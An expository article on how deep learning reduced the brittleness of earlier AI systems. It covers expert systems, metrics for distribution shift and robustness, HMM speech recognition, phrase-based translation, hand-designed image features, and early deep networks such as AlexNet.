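# AI abilities whose earlier brittleness deep learning largely removed

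## What brittleness is and how to tell that it has been cured

In artificial intelligence (AI), brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when inputs differ from those a system was designed or trained for, in ways that hardly trouble a competent person. For example, a dictation program might make almost no mistakes while its owner reads aloud in a quiet study. In a kitchen where the tap is running and a child is talking, the same program might produce nonsense, even though a friend on the telephone could follow every word.

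For decades, much of AI behaved like that program. Computers could do many tasks only under narrow conditions, if at all. These included transcribing speech, translating between languages, recognising objects in photographs, answering questions on any subject and predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Between 2009 and the early 2020s, a family of methods called deep learning removed most of these limits. How thoroughly it did so matters for an old dispute about whether AI advances or merely produces one impressive demonstration after another.

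### The recurring-pattern thesis

Researchers were already complaining in the 1980s that expert systems were brittle. These programs store a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules, each with a pattern to look for and an action to take when the pattern matches. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not detect their own limits. His example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections and scored about as well as specialists within its intended use. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not death. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before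 the course ended.

When people's specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on more general knowledge. Expert systems had no general knowledge, and Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed in *CYC* to spend a decade writing it down for them.

The field mostly turned instead to programs that estimate patterns from examples, and these were brittle too. This is the basis of the recurring-pattern thesis, which holds that each AI paradigm succeeds within its own conditions, fails outside them, and gives way to another that does the same. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives roughly this history, from expert systems through the statistical machine learning of the 1990s and 2000s to deep learning, which rose around 2010 and turned out to be brittle "like all AI systems of the past". *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) draws the same parallel between expert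 systems and systems trained on large amounts of data.

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) provides a good measurement of brittleness in the statistical stage. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to pick out photographs containing cars, each on one of six popular image collections. They used a score that rewards ranking pictures with cars above pictures without. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on new pictures from their own collection and 27.5% on pictures from the other five. The score fell by about half even though the task was the same and most of the collections came from the internet.

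A real cure would count against the thesis, but how much depends on which version one holds. The weak version, that every paradigm fails somewhere, has little content, and no cure could refute it. The more interesting version is that even the successes stay fragile. It predicts that a system that transcribes speech well in the laboratory will keep failing in kitchens until another paradigm arrives, which will then fail under other conditions. A single task on which the failures disappeared and did not return would be a counterexample to this version.

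### What a neural network is

Deep learning uses neural networks, which are essentially very long formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each dot. The first layer computes many weighted sums of those numbers, applies a simple rule to each (for instance, turning negative results into zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with them. The last layer gives one score for each possible answer, such as cat, bus or teapot. "Deep" means that there are many layers. The weights determine how much each input counts in each sum, and a large network has millions or billions of them.

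The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. During training, the computer runs the formula on a photograph that a person has labelled, measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error. It shifts all the weights a little in the helpful direction and goes on to the next photograph. After millions of such steps, the network may recognise cats very well, although nobody has written rules for recognising them. Developers then usually freeze the weights and put the network to use.

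This procedure doesn't favor the clues that a person would think relevant. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a green lower half is as useful a clue as a pair of horns. Mitchell calls this shortcut learning, in which a system gets the right answers on the training data, but sometimes for the wrong reasons. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that developers nearly always draw the test examples at random from the same pool as the training examples. The cows in the test therefore stand on grass too, so the usual test will not expose the shortcut.

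The shortcut shows up under distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts, which researchers make by blurring or otherwise altering existing pictures, from natural shifts, which consist of unaltered pictures collected in a different way. Robustness to synthetic shifts turned out to be a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, so evidence that brittleness has been cured should come mainly from natural shifts.

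### Three tests of a cure

A cure, then, means that a known failure disappears on unfamiliar inputs, without retraining or hand repair for each new setting. Three tests make this concrete:

1. The old failure is gone on data from a new source, without retraining.
2. The gap between results on familiar and unfamiliar data has shrunk towards the gap that people show.
3. No equally serious failure has taken the old one's place.

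The ban on retraining exists because retraining can hide brittleness. Engineers could train the dictation program on a thousand hours of kitchen recordings and announce that it now works in kitchens, but it might still fail in cars. Lohn makes the same point about domain adaptation, which adjusts a system to a new kind of data but does not make it more reliable on data unlike what it has seen. A developer who trains on recordings from all over the internet has probably included kitchens, cars and most other places, so hardly anything is unfamiliar to the system. That is a cure for someone dictating in a kitchen, but it is a weaker objection to the recurring-pattern thesis, since one could say that the system's "own conditions" had just grown very large.

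Comparison with people matters because some shifts make a task harder for everyone. Lohn reproduces figures from tests of a speech system called Deep Speech 2, in which human transcribers got 5.8% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings and 11.8% on recordings with real background noise. The system's error rate rose from 5.2% to 21.6%. That is about a fourfold increase, compared with a doubling for people, and the excess is the brittleness to be cured. With photographs, a shift may barely affect people. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people scored about equally well on the test pictures of ImageNet, the standard collection for object recognition, and on a later replication of that test called ImageNetV2. A model that gets 75% on one should therefore get 75% on the other, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training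 (CLIP)* (2022). Most models of the time lost about 12 points.

Lohn disagrees with the usual description of deep networks as brittle. Lohn damaged a thousand ImageNet pictures in ten ways (such as blur, noise, darkness and blocked-out patches) at ten strengths each, and ran five networks on them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, and Lohn concluded that the decline was not so starkly different from that of people. But the experiment didn't test people, and in earlier work that Lohn cites, people did better than machines on most kinds of damage. Networks' accuracy can also be far below people's even if it falls gradually. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat every lost point of accuracy as a breakdown.

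Whether a new failure is "equally serious" is a matter of judgement and depends on whether the user can notice it. When a physician entered a bacterium that MYCIN did not recognize, it replied "unrecognized response", which annoyed the physician but harmed nobody. Its bad advice on cholera, however, looked exactly like its good advice. A system that exchanged visible failures for hidden ones might score better and yet be more dangerous. This is the worry about hallucination, which is fluent output that the input or the facts do not support.

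### Scoring speech, pictures and translations

The standard measure for speech is the word error rate. It compares the system's transcript with a careful human one, the reference, and counts the fewest changes that would turn one into the other:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose somebody says "please call me back after lunch" and the system writes "please call back after the launch". It has dropped "me", added "the" and replaced "lunch" with "launch", which makes three errors for six spoken words, or 50%. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through a real telephone utterance of 13 words with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, which comes to 76.9%.

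The word error rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of insertions. If a caller says only "hello" and the system writes "hello there my friend", it has made three errors on one spoken word, a rate of 300%, even though it got that word right. McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005), in *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, object that such a figure is hard to interpret, and that an "accuracy" computed as one minus the error rate can fall below zero. Some words can be correct even when the rate is exactly 100%. In an example from *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025), the reference is "some things are worth noting" and the output is "something worth nothing period", which gives five errors on five reference words although "worth" is correct.

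Scorers usually tidy both texts first, removing every "um" and treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same, so that spelling habits do not count as recognition errors. The measure gives every word equal weight, so missing "Tuesday" counts as much as missing "of". Jurafsky and Martin say researchers generally agree that this is a defect, but have found it hard to agree on a replacement that suits every use.

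Object recognition is hard to score for a different reason, because photographs can contain more than one thing. The ImageNet challenge, a contest with 1,000 categories and more than a million images, gave each picture a single label. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a system that correctly answered "apple" would be marked wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organisers therefore let each system name five categories per picture. Top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none of the five matches the label; top-1 error allows a single guess. If a system lists apple, pear, strawberry, plum and bowl, in that order, for the strawberry picture, its answer counts as an error under top-1 but not under top-5. Missing labels still distort top-1 scores. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports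 that they account for up to 60% of models' apparent errors, and shows a picture of an ox beside a barn and a fence that is labelled only "ox".

Translation has no single right answer to compare with, so the most trusted scores come from people. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes the main methods. In direct assessment, a bilingual reader scores each passage from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained specialist marks and classifies every error, and the passage loses five points for each major error and one for each minor error, so two major errors and one minor error give −11. In the paper's own method, readers first mark the errors and then score the passage out of 100 with the errors in view. In one of the paper's examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German using the verb for entering data, and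 the translation received 70%.

Scorers often disagree with each other and rush, so a tie between machine and human translators may only mean that the scorers missed errors. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, examined the scoring of English-to-Russian translations for WMT, the field's annual conference, where scorers spent a median of 34 seconds per passage. They gave a sample of the same translations to 13 professional translators, who took a median of more than six minutes per passage and found about seven times as many errors. On the sample, the conference's direct marks left seven of eight competitors, one of them a human translator, in a statistical tie, while the professionals' marks separated the eight into seven distinct groups. The professionals also used a more detailed form, but a control group that used the conference's own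 method and spent two and a half minutes per passage found five times as many errors as the conference's scorers had. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from who does the scoring and how carefully they do it.

### Effective robustness

These scores describe performance on one test. Judging whether brittleness has been cured requires comparing scores on two tests, and subtracting one from the other can mislead because the tests may differ in difficulty. In Torralba and Efros's study, classifiers trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7% on ImageNet's own pictures and 33.9% on the other collections. The second score was higher mainly because two of those collections were easy, so subtraction would give a meaningless negative value for brittleness.

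There is a further complication. When Taori and colleagues plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models, with accuracy on the standard test along one axis and accuracy on ImageNetV2 along the other, the points fell almost exactly on a line. Every model did worse on the new pictures, but a model that was better on the old ones was predictably better on the new ones too. So a higher score on unfamiliar data may show only that a model is better all round. Effective robustness is what remains after subtracting that expected improvement:

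ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here f is the model, acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that a fitted line predicts for an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. To fit the line, researchers convert each accuracy x into its logit, ln(x) − ln(1 − x), which is the log of the odds of a right answer, and draw a straight line through the converted points. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the procedure step by step.

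Taori and colleagues invented the two models' accuracies in the following example to illustrate the problem, and the baseline is also invented. Suppose that for ordinary models the shift halves the odds of a right answer. A model with 80% accuracy on the standard test has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, so β predicts 66.7% accuracy under the shift. A model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, so β predicts 81.8%.

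| Invented example | Standard test | Shifted test | Drop | Predicted by β | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

Model B scores one point higher on the shifted test, but Model A is more robust because it does better on that test than you would expect from its ordinary accuracy.

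A model with positive effective robustness can still be brittle. Model A still loses five points, and if people lose none on the same pictures, five points of the old failure remain. A change in training could also raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both tests. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the gain or loss in accuracy on the shifted test compared with the same model before the change.

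The measure also relies on the standard test resembling the data each model was trained on. This holds for models trained on ImageNet. For a model trained on another collection, ImageNet may itself be unfamiliar, which makes the model's position relative to the line hard to interpret. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this problem.

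## Before 2010: systems assembled from separate parts

In the 2000s, the leading systems for speech, translation and object recognition were pipelines. Engineers built the parts separately, and each part passed its output to the next. Computers estimated most of the numbers inside the parts from examples, but people decided what each part would measure and ignore. These decisions kept the problems small enough for the computers of the time, but they also caused many of the systems' failures.

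### Speech recognition

*The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2007) describes the standard speech recogniser. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a window of sound about 25 milliseconds long and measures the energy in about 20 frequency bands, spaced roughly to match human hearing. It then converts these measurements and their rates of change into a list of about 40 numbers, called a frame.

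The acoustic model gives the probability of a series of frames for any proposed words. English has about 40 basic sounds, or phones, and "bat" contains three of them. Each phone has its own hidden Markov model, usually a chain of three states that correspond roughly to the beginning, middle and end of the sound. With each new frame, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next one, with fixed probabilities. Each state also has a probability distribution for how likely each frame is during that part of the phone. The states are "hidden" because the microphone records only the frames.

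The distribution is normally a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, which can have separate peaks for different accents or for men and women. A phone's sound also depends on its neighbours, so the "oo" in "mood" differs from the "oo" in "cool". Engineers therefore made a separate model for each phone between each pair of neighbours. With 40 phones that gives 64,000 models, too many to estimate from the available recordings, so they grouped similar states until 1,000 to 10,000 remained.

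A pronunciation dictionary lists the phones in each word, which lets the program string phone models together into words. Finally, an n-gram language model estimates how likely the words are, judging each word only by the few before it. The estimates come from counting in large collections of text:

P(lunch | back after) ≈ count("back after lunch") ÷ count("back after")

If the three words never occur together in the text, the program falls back on counts of two. To transcribe a recording, it searches for the word sequence W that maximises

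P(sound | W) × P(W)

By Bayes' rule, this is also the most probable word sequence given the sound, because the probability of the sound is the same for every candidate. If "lunch" and "launch" fit a noisy recording equally well, the language model will give "call me back after lunch" the higher probability.

To simplify the arithmetic, the acoustic model falsely assumes that frames are independent of one another given the states, so the program multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a speaker's accent makes each frame of a vowel twice as likely under the wrong phone as under the right one. If the vowel lasts a tenth of a second, the program multiplies ten such ratios and gets odds of 1,024 to 1 for the wrong phone. But the ten frames are nearly copies of one another, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence. Engineers compensated for the inflated odds by multiplying the logarithm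 of the language model's probability by a constant, typically between 8 and 20.

Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, measured how much the independence assumption contributed to recognition errors. Their deliberately simple recogniser got 18% of words wrong on newspaper sentences read aloud by 18 people. They sorted all the frames in these recordings by the state that best matched them, then replaced each frame with a random one from the same state. The scrambled recordings satisfied the independence assumption, although the bell curves fitted the frames as badly as before. The error rate fell to 0.6%. When they restored only the first real frame in each state's stretch, fewer than a third of all frames, the rate rose to 5.7%.

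The fall from 18% to 0.6% overstates how much a better model could reduce errors. Independent frames carry more information than real ones, so the scrambled recordings were also easier to recognize. Scrambling also mixed the speakers' voices. When Wegmann and Gillick drew replacements only from the same speaker, the error rate was 2.0%. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the independence assumption was a major source of errors.

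Another assumption was that the training recordings resembled the speech that the system would meet in use. Engineers tried to repair mismatches by adapting the system to each speaker. People with longer vocal tracts have lower resonances, for instance, so one method rescales the frequency bands to compensate. Another, maximum likelihood linear regression, moves the centres of the bell curves:

new centre = A × old centre + b

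The program makes a rough transcript, chooses the matrix A and the vector b that make the recording most probable given that transcript, and then transcribes the recording again. Although this is automatic, it is still a form of retraining for each new voice, so it does not meet the definition of a cure. It also requires a first transcript that is good enough to learn from.

By the mid-2000s the repairs had become elaborate. Gales and Young describe a Cambridge University system for English news broadcasts with about 9,000 states, an average of 36 bell curves per state, a 59,000-word vocabulary and a language model estimated from 1.4 billion words. It transcribed each programme several times with different models, adapting the models between passes, and combined the results by a kind of vote. The best version had a word error rate of 9.8% on one set of broadcasts and 14.7% on another with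 more background noise, music and non-native speakers. Gales and Young conclude that even the best systems remained vulnerable to strong accents, noise and spontaneous speech.

### Phrase-based translation

Translation systems also multiplied probabilities from separate parts. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) compared ways of building the main part, the phrase table, which lists short runs of foreign words with their possible translations. A program first works out which words correspond in a large collection of translated sentences, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament. It then collects matching runs of words and estimates their probabilities by counting.

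These "phrases" need not be grammatical units. The usual German for "there is" is "es gibt", literally "it gives", and neither phrase is a grammatical unit. When Koehn and colleagues restricted the table to grammatical units, translations got worse.

The manual of Moses, an open-source translation program, works through the sentence "das ist ein kleines haus" with a toy translation table. For "das ist", the table gives "this is" with probability 0.8 and "it is" with probability 0.2. For "das" alone, it gives "the" (0.4), "this" (0.1) and "it" (0.1). The program starts with an empty English sentence, picks a run of untranslated German words, appends one of the listed translations and marks the German words as done. It keeps many partial translations at once and drops the weak ones. Even for this five-word sentence, it generates 453 partial translations.

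Four models score each candidate: the phrase table, a language model for English, a reordering model, and a word penalty that controls length. Each has a weight λ:

score = λ₁ log(phrase table) + λ₂ log(language model) + λ₃ log(reordering) + λ₄ log(word penalty)

With the manual's weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0, "this is a small house" gets −1.83 from the phrase table, −27.09 from the language model and 0 for reordering, because it keeps the German word order, for a total of −28.92. "It is a small house" loses with −30.33, almost entirely because "it is" has a lower probability in the phrase table than "this is".

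The reordering model only counts how many words the program skips when it translates phrases out of order, and adds a penalty for each. That suits languages with similar word order, but German can put the object first. "Menschen beschreibt Putin" means "Putin describes people", but Moses produced "people describes putin". Reducing the penalty did not help the ordinary system, but it did help a version that also used grammatical labels, because its label model gave a higher score to a singular noun before "describes". A low penalty can cause trouble elsewhere, because long jumps are often arbitrary. According to the manual, limiting them often improves translations.

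The typical failure, though, came from phrases missing from the table. Without an entry for "es gibt", the program would have to translate word by word and might well write "it gives". More text helped, but it also brought in more rare phrases. When Koehn and colleagues increased their training data from 10,000 to 320,000 sentence pairs, the number of distinct phrase pairs grew from 84,000 to about 3.2 million, slightly faster than the text. They attribute this growth to the many pairs that occurred only once. Allowing phrases longer than three words brought little improvement, presumably because long phrases seldom recur.

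The probabilities for rare phrases were also unreliable. If an English phrase occurred only once, the system gave the one German phrase matched with it a probability of 1, even if the match was accidental. So Koehn and colleagues added a check on whether the individual words were plausible translations of each other. This raised the score by up to 0.01 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with a human translation.

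Another limitation was that the phrase table scored each phrase without regard to the phrases around it. *The Operation Sequence Model* (Durrani, Schmid and colleagues) calls this the phrasal independence assumption and proposes a model without it. In the standard system, only the language model connected neighbouring phrases, and it looked back just a few words.

### Object recognition

A photograph's raw brightness values change when the light or the camera moves, even if the object stays the same. Engineers therefore designed descriptors, lists of numbers intended to change as little as possible. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, presents the best known of them, SIFT:

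1. The program searches the picture at several sizes for spots that stand out from their surroundings. A picture of 500 by 500 dots gives about 2,000.
2. It finds the main direction in which brightness changes around each spot and measures everything relative to that direction, so that turning the picture makes no difference.
3. It lays a four-by-four grid over the area and adds up, in each cell, how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.
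4. It scales the list to a standard length, which cancels changes in contrast, caps every number at 0.2 so that a few strong edges cannot dominate, and scales the list again.

Lowe chose the 0.2 by experiment. SIFT works despite changes in size, rotation and contrast because Lowe anticipated them and built in a remedy for each. It works less well under other changes. As a flat surface was tilted further away from the camera, the share of correct matches fell, though it stayed above 50% up to a tilt of 50 degrees. SIFT resembles the expert systems that McCarthy criticised in that its reach depended on what its designer had foreseen.

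SIFT is good at finding a particular object again, such as the same toy in a cluttered room. Recognising any chair is harder because chairs look different from one another. One method, the bag of visual words, matches each descriptor to the most similar of several thousand standard ones and counts how often each standard one occurs. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples, then uses the counts to classify the picture as showing a chair or not. These counts don't include where in the picture the descriptors occur, so later systems counted them separately in different parts of the picture.

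Another approach kept the arrangement. According to *Mid-level Elements for Object Detection* (2015), Dalal and Triggs introduced histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) in 2005. Like SIFT, HOG tallies the directions of brightness changes, but over a grid covering the whole object, which gives a template of its outline. Deformable part models add smaller templates for the parts and let them move a little, with a penalty for shifting. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) gives a car's window, body and wheels as example parts. These models won the 2007, 2008 and 2009 detection contests of PASCAL VOC, a standard picture collection with 20 categories.

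The movable parts may have mattered less than the model's name suggests. *How important are Deformable Parts in the Deformable Parts Model?* (2012) grouped the training examples of each category by appearance and gave each group its own template. With these groups, switching off the movement of the parts reduced performance very little. Much of the system's tolerance for variety thus seems to have come from storing more templates.

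### Slower progress around 2010

Speech recognition had improved considerably. Gales and Young put the error rate on recorded telephone conversations at around 50% in 1995 and well below 20% by the time of their review. At an official evaluation in autumn 1997, six research groups had error rates of 35% to 43% on the second Switchboard collection of such calls, according to ISIP, a university speech laboratory. By 2010, Wegmann and Gillick put the rate on natural speech at about 15%, while the usual estimate for people was 4%. They thought that the gains from more recordings and better training methods had slowed and might have "run their course". Gales and Young had been more hopeful. They accepted that hidden Markov models must eventually reach a limit, but thought it was still some way off.

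Object detection offers clearer numbers. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, say that progress on PASCAL VOC was slow from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining systems and varying successful methods. The contest's measure, average precision, is high when a detector finds most of the objects and is more confident about them than about its false alarms. Girshick and colleagues list these scores, in per cent, on the 2010 test pictures:

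| System | Car | Cat | Bird | Potted plant | Mean of 20 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 49.7 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 10.8 | 33.4 |
| Bag of visual words | 36.8 | 46.1 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| Regionlets | 54.5 | 51.2 | 25.9 | 14.3 | 39.7 |
| SegDPM | 50.6 | 50.8 | 25.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 |

SegDPM, the leading system in 2013, added several more components to deformable part models, including a separate system for dividing pictures into regions. It nearly doubled the score for cats but gained less than one point for cars. Girshick and colleagues had a reason to stress the plateau because they were presenting a rival method. The mean score did rise by seven points, but the best system remained very poor at finding birds and plants.

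*Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) suggests why better classifiers were not enough. Researchers asked people to recognise objects from HOG features alone, in regions that a deformable part model had already picked out as likely objects. People did no better than the model on cars and only slightly better on chairs, though cats left more room for improvement. People have no practice with such pictures, so their scores are an imperfect guide to what a program could extract. But they did better with the original photographs, which indicates that HOG had discarded useful detail before the classifier received anything. The researchers recommended work on better features.

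Replacing the features was hard because engineers had fitted the other parts around them. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) notes that researchers had spent several years tuning deformable part models for HOG features. With different features, they could not assume that the same number of parts or templates would still work.

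## 2009 to 2014: networks learn the features that engineers had designed

In speech recognition, researchers at first used neural networks to replace only the Gaussian mixtures, which scored how well each frame of sound fitted each state of a hidden Markov model. They kept the hidden Markov models, the pronunciation dictionary and the language model. In object recognition, networks replaced both the descriptors and the classifier. In both fields, the networks learned from examples what to measure, a choice engineers had previously made by hand.

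### A network inside the speech recogniser

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe this hybrid on behalf of four research groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The network typically takes in 11 frames at once, a little over a tenth of a second of sound, and gives the probability that the middle frame belongs to each state. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

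P(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × P(sound) ÷ P(state)

P(sound) is the same for every state, so the program leaves it out and divides the network's output by the state's share of the training frames. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 60% and the start of a "b" 30%. If silence makes up 20% of the training frames and the start of a "b" makes up 0.1%, their scores are 3 and 300. The "b" therefore fits the sound far better, although silence had the higher probability.

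To train the network, researchers needed the right state for every frame, and 300 hours of speech contain more than 100 million frames. The old recogniser supplied these states by using each recording and its correct transcript to work out which state each frame most likely belonged to. In experiments on spoken web searches, a better old recogniser produced a better network.

The idea of using neural networks in speech recognisers was about twenty years old. Early versions had a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and their gains were too small to displace Gaussian mixture models. Deeper networks began to succeed in 2009 on TIMIT, a small standard speech collection. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) applied one to the Switchboard telephone calls. Its word error rate was 18.5%, compared with 27.4%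 for a mixture-based system trained on the same 309 hours of speech. An older recogniser needed 2,000 hours of speech, speaker adaptation and several recognition passes to reach 18.6%.

Hinton and colleagues list results for five tasks, one of them with two test sets:

| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with mixtures | Error with deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, test set 1 | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
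| Switchboard, test set 2 | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (sentences with an error) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with far more training data) | 12.3% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

Deep networks reduced the error rate by about a third on Switchboard, but only 7% on broadcast news and 9% on YouTube. One likely reason is that the older systems for news and YouTube already adapted to each speaker, while the Switchboard one did not. When both systems adapted to each speaker, the error rate on Switchboard was 20.4% for the mixtures and 16.4% for the deep network, a reduction of about a fifth (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2013).

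On the second Switchboard test set, the gain came from more input context and more layers. A network with one hidden layer and a single frame of input got 26.0% of words wrong, more than the mixtures did. Adding five frames on each side lowered this to 22.4%, and arranging about the same number of weights in seven hidden layers lowered it to 17.1%. Yu and colleagues report 22.1% for a single hidden layer widened to 16,000 units, so size alone did not match the gain from depth.

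Depth also made some of the engineers' adjustments nearly redundant. In *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, Seide, Li and colleagues (2011) found that rescaling the frequency bands to suit the length of a speaker's vocal tract reduced the mixtures' errors by 9%, but the deep network's by only 2%. Apparently the network had already learned to discount most of that difference between voices. On TIMIT, networks did better with the plain energy in each frequency band than with the processed features that engineers had designed for the mixtures.

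### Convolution and weight sharing

An object can appear anywhere in a photograph. If every unit in the first layer had its own weight for every dot, the network would have to learn to detect an edge separately in each place. A convolutional network avoids this by applying one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. Take a row of seven brightness values, dark on the left and bright on the right:

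2 2 2 9 9 9 9

The filter (−1, +1) subtracts each value from its right-hand neighbour, which gives:

0 0 7 0 0 0

The 7 marks the edge. If the edge moves one step to the right, the row becomes 2 2 2 2 9 9 9 and the output becomes 0 0 0 7 0 0. The same two weights detect the edge in both places. This reuse, called weight sharing, requires only two weights, whereas six outputs with separate weights for all seven inputs would need 42.

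Many networks then apply pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group. If the groups are pairs, both outputs above become 0 7 0, which removes the small shift. A shift from one pair into the next would still change the result.

In an image network the filters are two-dimensional, and training sets their weights. Later layers filter the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and parts of objects. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained such networks to read handwritten digits, but recognizing ordinary objects in photographs required larger networks and many more examples.

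### ImageNet and AlexNet

The examples came from ImageNet, which appeared in 2009. Its creators gathered more than 14 million pictures from the web and paid online workers to sort them into more than 20,000 categories, taken from the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database. The annual contest began in 2010 and used about 1.2 million training pictures and 150,000 test pictures in 1,000 categories. More than fifty institutions had taken part by the time *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* was published. The 2010 winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

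In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the winning network, which became known as AlexNet. It has 60 million weights and passes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels through five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers.

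The first layer has 96 filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes about 35,000 weights. If each unit in the layer had its own weight for every input value, the layer would need about 44 billion. After training, many of the filters responded to edges at particular angles and others to blobs of colour. The network had learned to detect edge directions, which engineers had designed SIFT and HOG to measure.

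With 60 million weights and 1.2 million pictures, a network can fit accidental details of its training pictures and then do badly on new ones, a problem called overfitting. The team used two main remedies:

- They enlarged the training set with randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the pictures, and varied the colour and intensity of the light.
- They used dropout in two of the ordinary layers. At each training step, the program set each unit's output to zero with a probability of one half, so no unit could depend on particular others being active. After training, all the units worked, with their outputs halved.

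The designers no longer had to choose the features, but they still relied on their knowledge of photographs. They knew that a mirrored cat is still a cat and that an edge looks the same in any corner of a picture.

Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once. The rule that turns negative results into zero also saved time. A smaller test network reached the same training error six times faster with this rule than with an older, S-shaped one.

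The winning figure makes the network look slightly better than it was, because it comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which the team had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. Five networks trained only on the contest's pictures gave 16.4%, the figure in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. A single network gave 18.2%, which was still eight points ahead of the runner-up.

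### Learned features on other tasks

Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) tested in *DeCAF* whether AlexNet's features were useful beyond ImageNet's own categories. They trained a near-copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, froze its weights, and ran pictures from an older collection, Caltech-101, through it. They then trained a simple classifier on the numbers from one of the network's last layers. With 30 training pictures per category, the classifier got 86.9% right. The best earlier system, which combined five hand-designed features, got 84.3%, and a small convolutional network trained without ImageNet got 65.5%. A network as large as AlexNet would generally overfit badly if trained from scratch on so few pictures.

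Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, chose tasks progressively less like ImageNet's. They used OverFeat, a publicly available network similar to AlexNet, to represent each picture as 4,096 numbers from one of the network's late layers, and trained a support vector machine on those numbers. The table compares the results with those of the best earlier systems that did not use such networks. The scores for objects and for attributes of people are average precision, and the others are accuracy.

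| Task | Best earlier system | Network features |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in PASCAL VOC 2007 | 71.1% | 77.2% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 64.0% | 69.0% |
| 200 bird species | 56.8% | 61.8% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7% | 86.8% |
| Attributes of people, such as wearing a hat | 69.9% | 73.0% |

The earlier bird system even had the advantage of training pictures with the birds' body parts marked. But the network features' scores depended on adding cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures. Without these copies, the features scored below the best earlier systems on scenes, birds and flowers.

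Razavian and colleagues also tested the network features on finding other photographs of the same building or object, the kind of task for which SIFT was designed. The features were ahead on three collections and slightly behind on sculptures. On Oxford buildings they scored 68.0%, compared with 81.7% for the best specialised method.

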